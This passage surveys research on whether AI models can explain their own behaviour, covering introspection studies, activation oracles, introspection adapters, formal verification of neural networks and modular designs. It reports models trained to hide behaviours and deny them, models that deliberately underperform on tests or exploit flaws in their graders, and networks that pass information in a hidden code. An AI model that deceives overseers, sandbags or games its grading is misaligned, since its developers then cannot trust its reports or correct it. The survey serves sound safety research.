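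The models became better at predicting themselves, even on a type of question that wasn't in the training data. In one test, a user described a quarrel, said who they thought was wrong, and asked for a verdict. Before training, the smaller model always predicted that its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Afterwards, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of those where it wouldn't. The larger model still recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion mattered, up from none.

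Predicting the effect of an edit is less useful than explaining a behaviour, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the effect. The researchers also trained the models to write full explanations. On new cases, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to themselves by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both themselves and each other. For each model being predicted, both trained on the same 23,944 examples. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation.

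### Why one test finds an advantage and the other doesn't

These results could both be right. An outsider in Mayne's experiment knew only one answer from the model it was explaining, while Karvonen's outsiders had learned from thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. A model may start with knowledge of its own habits that an outsider can learn from enough examples.

The advantage may also be too small for the later experiment to detect. In Mayne's data, a perfect explanation would have raised the predictors' accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. An advantage of 4.3% of that is about 1.3 points, which a test with 1,400 to 1,500 questions, like Karvonen's, could easily miss.

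But Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage using the same two small models as Karvonen's. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained each model to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. Qwen was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time.

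Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear when the questions are varied. A model might have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can benefit from any private information. It can learn this quickly for one kind of hint, but only slowly for everything people ask a chatbot.

Researchers could test whether a model has privileged access to itself by giving outsiders more and more examples of its behaviour and comparing how accurately the outsiders and the model answer the same questions. If the gap closed, the model's advantage would be knowledge that others can acquire. If the gap levelled off above zero, however many examples the outsiders saw, that would be good evidence of privileged access.

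### Changing the activations

Researchers can also test an explanation of a model's internals by altering activations. Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", which a model would normally complete with "France". They replaced the activations at "Paris" in some layers with those from "Rome is the capital of" and checked whether the answer became "Italy". The replacement changes the answer at some layers but not at others.

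They trained models to predict these outcomes. Qwen was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama predicting Qwen and 5.0% for Qwen without the training. The correct answers came from carrying out the replacements, so they didn't depend on anyone's opinion of how the network works.

The researchers also trained models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B stand for. The training descriptions were less certain to be correct here, because an automated method had proposed them. Llama's new descriptions predicted when features would be active slightly better than the ones it was trained on, which suggests that some of the training descriptions were poor.

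Llama scored 76 out of 100 for describing its own features, and Qwen scored 70 for describing Llama's. However, the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77 on the newer model's features. The advantage on this task therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which a closely related model can also have.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour, so the explanations it learns may be out of date. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, and is trained to say that removing the hint changes its answer. If the training also makes it ignore the hint and answer B in both cases, it will describe its old behaviour even if it has learned the training data perfectly.

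Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this needn't happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for answering ordinary questions differently than before. Its behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

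In another experiment, they also taught the model to answer nonsense questions, without any explanations. It could still predict how removing a hint would affect its answers to them, with 90.5% accuracy on questions it had seen and 79.8% on new ones. Without this extra training, the model predicted those answers only at chance level.

Guo and colleagues tested the connection between the model's answer and its explanation by copying activations between prompts with the same hint but different answers. When copying shifted the answer, the explanation tended to shift in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This is evidence that both depend on the same internal information.

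Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new one. The correlation between answers and explanations was also lower, at 0.53. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty, which kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions. Guo's models each learned about only one kind of influence, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold for explanations in general.

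### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Someone could give it the activations from part of a conversation and ask what they represent.

The difficulty is telling whether its answer really comes from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two earlier methods of this kind. A typical benchmark question gives the method activations from a text about the United States and asks for the country's currency. The researchers gave the same questions to a model that saw only the text:

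| Model | Text only | Trained method (LIT) | Untrained method (Patchscopes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Access to the activations didn't improve results overall, so success on these questions doesn't show that a method reveals anything about the other model's thinking. Activations often contain enough information to reconstruct much of the text, so the describing model can answer from its own knowledge. It did so even when the researchers set up the test so that it had information the other model lacked.

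Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits to a prompt would change Gemma's behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.810 when it could also use an oracle. Sparse autoencoders didn't help either.

Such tools have done better at finding behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. For example, a model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word internally even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. In Karvonen's cases, the cause was already in the prompt. Another tool describes activations in English. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

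### Adapters that make models report on themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to describe habits they had picked up in training. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a different behaviour into each. One copy downplayed fire risks, and another kept mentioning tidal pools. The researchers had chosen each behaviour, so they knew its correct description.

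They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the copies. With the adapter in place, a copy should describe its own behaviour when asked. A second round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and had learned to deny them. An investigating model questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best competing tool that examined the model's internals.

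The adapter also produces many false alarms. On a model without a planted behaviour, it tends to report behaviours from its own training data. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of the adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and 33.0% of the replies mentioned something like deliberate underperformance. So did 15.8% of replies from models that had other hidden behaviours and weren't underperforming.

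The adapter can also miss the reason behind a set of habits. One model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. With the adapter, its descriptions of itself included 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the goal of getting high grades.

### Why is the account false?

The counterfactual test showed that GPT-5.2's explanation for going straight on was wrong, but not why the model gave it. The model may have been unable to detect what decided its choice. Training may have rewarded it for giving respectable reasons. Or it might have had access to the real reason and hidden it. The test would give the same result in each case, so distinguishing these causes requires other evidence.

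Researchers can test whether the model had access to the reason for its choice by altering the activations that determine that choice. If the choice changes but the explanation stays the same, the explanation probably isn't based on what determined the choice. But an explanation that concealed the real reason might also stay the same, so researchers should also try to elicit a true account with a little training. Shenoy and colleagues more than doubled the rate of correct reports in one model by adding the same list of numbers to its activations at a single layer. Such a small change is unlikely to add much information about the model's own workings, so that information was probably there already.

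If rewards are to blame, explanations should become less faithful during the training that uses them. Researchers can check this by running the counterfactual test on versions of the model saved before and after that training. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with the open model Olmo 3, and their results suggest that explanations may have become more faithful during the later stages of training. This is evidence against a general decline, but another developer's rewards could have a different effect.

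Researchers can also look for false explanations on subjects where the truth would be embarrassing. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, the models' explanations were more likely to mislead if the changed fact was education or occupation, but not if it was race, sex or age. They conclude that the misleading explanations came mostly from the models' difficulty in describing their reasoning, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

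Deliberate deception is the hardest cause to detect, because the model may recognise a test and behave consistently with its story until the test is over. A good average score on questions about income and diabetes is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding something. Introspection adapters and searches of the activations are better suited to detecting deception, since they don't rely on the model answering honestly. Shenoy's results show that an adapter can bring out information a model has learned to deny. But researchers had trained those models to deny it, and a model that developed its own reasons to deceive might conceal them differently.

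### One opaque system explaining another

Nearly all of these methods use one opaque system to examine another, because the predictors, investigators, oracles and adapters are also neural networks whose weights nobody can read. If people can't trust a model's account of itself, it isn't obvious why they should trust a second model's account of it. The experiments with benchmark questions support this concern, since the second model's descriptions sometimes reflected its own knowledge rather than the first model's.

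The usual reply is that checking an explanation can be much easier than finding one. It took a capable model to suspect that the names "max" and "min" had confused Gemma, but anyone can test this by renaming them, collecting 30 replies to each version and counting the mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their labels are valid however capable the investigator is, because they come from rerunning the target model.

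This also means a tool can be useful even when most of its guesses are wrong. If an adapter produces ten guesses and only one is right, testers can find it by checking each one. For example, they can check a guess that the model downplays fire risks by asking the model a few questions about fires.

The reply has limits. When the answers are long, another model often has to judge whether they show the behaviour, although people can check a sample of its judgements. Someone also has to choose which changes to try, and could miss a trigger as simple as the year in the prompt.

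Some explanations are also hard to check. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Removing everything that looks like a test might also change the task, so a difference in behaviour could have several causes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tools for reading models are most needed in such cases, and that researchers should first try them on questions with known answers. Activation oracles did not help with those questions, which is a reason for caution about relying on them where nobody can check the answer.

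## Would it be enough to read only part of the system?

An AI that knows as much as a large language model may always contain more than people can read. People might still be safe if they could read the parts that decide what it does with that knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of neural networks as "giant inscrutable matrices", may have been thinking of something like this.

### What did Yudkowsky want instead?

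In a 2022 Twitter post, Yudkowsky wrote about mortal humans trying to secure 175 billion inscrutable floating-point numbers, the size of GPT-3. He meant securing them against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, found the post confusing because any AI that learns about the world will have a vast amount of learned content. Byrnes doubted that having only 175,000 numbers would help. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so that would leave fewer than nine numbers for each word and everything the person knows about it.

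Readers suggested several things Yudkowsky could have meant. He may have had no alternative in mind, and simply thought that people should stop building AI until somebody is clever enough to secure it. Or he may have wanted a learning algorithm that stores every concept in a format people understand, even if there are a billion concepts. On a third reading, he wanted an agent whose way of forming beliefs and choosing actions is known in advance:

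```
repeat:
    update the beliefs from the latest observations
    for each possible action:
        predict its results from the beliefs
        score those results by the goals
    take the action with the highest score
```

People could read this loop and the goals, but not the billions of beliefs. They could also prove things about the loop, such as that it never takes an action if another has a higher score.

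Yudkowsky's early work partly fits this reading. Yudkowsky (2002) sketched a design for general intelligence with many specialised, interdependent processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. This is far messier than the loop above, but each part has a known job. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalls a related plan from those years, in which programmers would write the AI's goals themselves and prove that it would keep them as it rewrote its own code. Its later versions might be unreadable, but people would still know what it was trying to do.

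All these designs assume that an AI's goals and its way of deciding are separate from its knowledge. In a language model, training produces all three together in the same weights, and nobody knows how to separate the goals from the rest.

### Readable goals and unreadable beliefs

An AI that knew much more than people do would have beliefs that nobody could follow, however clearly it stored them. If its goals were stored separately, people might still be able to check those. A patient can't check everything a surgeon knows either, but wants to be sure that the surgeon is trying to cure them. Goals might also be much shorter than knowledge, and so easier to read.

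The trouble is that goals refer to things in the world, and an AI can only recognise those things through its world model, the part that represents what exists and predicts what will happen. Suppose a warehouse robot scores possible routes like this:

```
score = parcels delivered − 1,000 × chance of hitting a person
```

Anyone can read this goal, but "person" in it means whatever activates node 7,302 in the robot's world model. The designers know only that this node is active for nearly all their test pictures of people. One day a worker kneels under a tarpaulin to mend a pipe, and the node stays almost inactive.

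On the direct route, the robot would deliver 12 parcels and have a 5% chance of hitting the worker, but it estimates that chance at 0.1%. It therefore scores the route at 12 − 1 = 11. On a longer route, it would deliver 9 parcels with no risk, for a score of 9, so it takes the direct one. With the right probability, the direct route would have scored 12 − 50 = −38.

Searching through many plans makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 routes, 200 of which pass too close to somebody, and the node misses the person on 1% of those 200. Two dangerous routes then look safe. They may also be among the shortest, because they cut through places where people work, so the robot could easily choose one even though the node catches 99% of the dangerous routes.

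An AI can also have the right concepts but strange beliefs. An AI that wants paperclips, for instance, might become convinced that it lives in a simulation whose creators will make real paperclips if it does something absurd. Its goal would look the same as before.

People who favour the split can reply that the designers don't have to read the whole world model, only the concepts that the goals mention. The designers could test node 7,302 on kneeling workers, or alter its activation and see whether the robot changes its route. This is far less work than deciphering a billion nodes, and for a warehouse robot it may be enough. But a general-purpose AI would need goals that mention harm, consent or honesty, and those concepts draw on much of the rest of the model. Concepts can also change as the AI learns. If the robot later splits node 7,302 into one node for staff and another for visitors,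 its goal might protect only the staff.

Some people would rather give an AI the goal of accepting correction, so that its developers could repair a faulty concept of "person" when they noticed it. But the AI would also need the right concepts of "correction" and "developer".

### Restricting how people build the system

Another reading of Yudkowsky's post starts from the word "secure". Engineers usually make a system secure by restricting how people may build it, rather than by accepting whatever some process produces and then inspecting it.

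If a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name and delete the records. The company can ban pasting and make programmers use one function that always treats the visitor's text as a name. This is safer than searching millions of lines of code for places where the attack might work. Reviewers then have to check that function and make sure nobody bypasses it. Jailbreaks are harder to prevent because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one series of tokens, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will keep them apart.

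Restricting a network's weights can guarantee something about its behavior even if nobody has read the network. Suppose every weight that multiplies an input or an activation must be zero or more, and each unit passes on its sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Then raising an input can never lower the output, however large the network is. A bank could use this to guarantee that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

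The same restriction would rule out the thermometer network, which needs its weights of −1 because the difference between two readings shrinks when the lower one rises. Every restriction excludes some programs. Ideally, it would exclude dangerous programs and those that resist proof, as the Collatz program does, while keeping the useful ones.

Developers of language models impose few restrictions of this kind. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", unlike traditional software. Nobody has yet found a restriction that rules out dangerous plans and still allows a language model's abilities.

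### What a guarantee needs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees about an AI that stays unreadable, using three components. A specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A world model, separate from the AI's own, predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A verifier then produces, in a form others can check, a proof that the AI meets the specification according to that model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

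This reverses the earlier split. The AI can remain opaque, but people need to be able to trust the world model, so ideally they would understand it.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

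A world model doesn't have to predict everything. To predict exactly where a pedestrian will walk, it would need to represent what they are thinking. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could instead allow a range of behaviour, all of which the proof must cover. Suppose pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, and a car needs 2 seconds to stop. In that time a pedestrian can move at most 6 metres. If everyone is more than 6 metres from any point the car will pass over while stopping, it can brake without hitting anyone, whichever way they move.

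A car that always kept this distance might never move on a crowded street, and a sprinter would break the assumption about speed. The car also has to know where the pedestrians are, so the proof depends on something like node 7,302.

One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

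```
(1 − ε)^n
```

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is useful only if somebody can justify a value for ε, which is much easier for a car's brakes than for the behaviour of a crowd.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That is plausible, but people might still be unable to read those models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be an AI with general abilities. Their method could therefore move the opacity from the AI into the world model. Their best reply is that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and writing them into a world model at least lets others criticise them.

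Writing the specification may be harder still. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider rules written in logic that use neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person". As with the warehouse robot, people could read such a rule but not the network that defines its key word.

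### What tools can prove about networks now

Existing tools mostly prove narrower claims, about a network's outputs for a given range of inputs. The simplest method calculates the range of each unit's output in turn. Suppose the first thermometer reads between 6.9 and 7.1 and the second between 2.9 and 3.1. The first unit in the thermometer network must output between 3.8 and 4.2, and the second must output 0, so the answer is between 3.8 and 4.2. This one calculation covers infinitely many pairs of readings.

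If both readings can be anywhere from 4 to 6, each of the first two units has a range from 0 to 2. Adding the ranges gives an answer between 0 and 4, but the true maximum is 2 because the two units are never active together. A tool can find this tighter limit by considering two cases. If the first reading is at least as high as the second, the second unit outputs 0 and the answer is at most 2. The other case gives the same limit. Splitting cases like this is called branch and bound, and the number of cases can double with every unit the tool has to split.

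*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven such tools on 25 sets of problems. The winning tool combines a more precise way of calculating ranges with branch and bound. In the main part of the competition, it settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

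The networks range from about 100 weights, in artificial logic problems designed to test the tools themselves, to 138 million in an image classifier. But some of the largest have very few inputs. One design with up to 67 million weights takes only two. The properties are also modest:

| Network | Size | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 weights | The estimate stays within a range, or moves in the right direction when an input changes |
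| Classifier for a robot's camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 |

The two transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of pictures correctly.

One set of problems concerns chatbots, for instance whether a system recognises when somebody asks if it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights sorts the lists into two classes. The tools try to prove that the small network gives the same answer for every list in a box drawn around the lists for known rephrasings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a new rephrasing could produce a list outside the box, where the proof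 doesn't apply.

The tools can also be wrong. In the main part, three tools gave 62 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and 55 of these came from one tool. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds. The researchers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

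GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights as the largest network in the competition. Faster tools might make up some of that difference, but someone would still have to specify the property to prove. "The label stays the same when the pixels change slightly" is easy to write as ranges of numbers, but nobody knows how to do that for "the model never helps a murderer".

### Would modules help?

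Some designers would divide an AI into modules that exchange only a little information. Each module could still be a large matrix, but people would specify the connections between them. In a self-driving car, for example, one network could send a second network a list of nearby objects with their types, positions and speeds, and the second could plan the route. If the car hit someone, investigators could check the list. If the person wasn't on it, the first network had failed to detect them. If the person was on it, the fault probably lay with the second network.

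But the list contains only what its designers thought of. A human driver slows down for a pedestrian who is staring at a phone, which the planner can't do if the list has no entry for where people are looking. Training the two networks together might lead the first to pass on this information in a hidden code. For example, it could learn to output a distance of 12.30 metres for an attentive pedestrian and 12.31 for a distracted one. The car would drive better, but the distance entry would no longer mean quite what it appeared to. Training the networks separately would avoid the hidden code, but the car would lose that improvement in driving.

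Both sides appeal to the brain. Supporters of modules point out that different regions handle vision, the choice of actions and the fine control of movement. Sceptics answer that cleverer animals seem to have more general-purpose tissue, such as the cortex, so flexible intelligence may be hard to divide into modules. Supporters reply that people exaggerate how flexible the cortex is. Its long-distance connections are mostly in place before birth, and recovery from a stroke relies largely on tissue beside the damage. But an artificial network's connections are usually fixed too, and changing their strengths is enough to give it very different abilities. The evidence from brains therefore doesn't show how far designers can divide an AI before it loses abilities.

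The two sides disagree less than they seem to. 1a3orn doubts that substantially more readable alternatives exist, but accepts in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that people can suggest ways to make current systems more interpretable. A written chain of thought is already a narrow channel of this kind, but GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning suggests that such channels may be hard to preserve as models improve.

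### A readable AI can still be dangerous

If somebody changed the 1,000 in the warehouse robot's formula to 1, the goal would be as readable as before, and anyone could see that the robot would now run a person over to deliver two more parcels. A readable formula protects people only if someone checks it and can stop the robot.

A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* writes that understanding an AI well often "just means you know how the AI will kill you." The commenter accepts that understanding can prevent particular failures, such as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an AI a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it outweighs everything else. Designers who know exactly how their AI weighs probabilities could rule this out, but they would have to rule out every other serious failure too before they could call the AI safe.

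Another commenter points out that understanding an AI also makes it much easier to improve. A team that worked out how its system reasons might use that knowledge to build a more powerful one before anyone knew how to make it safe.
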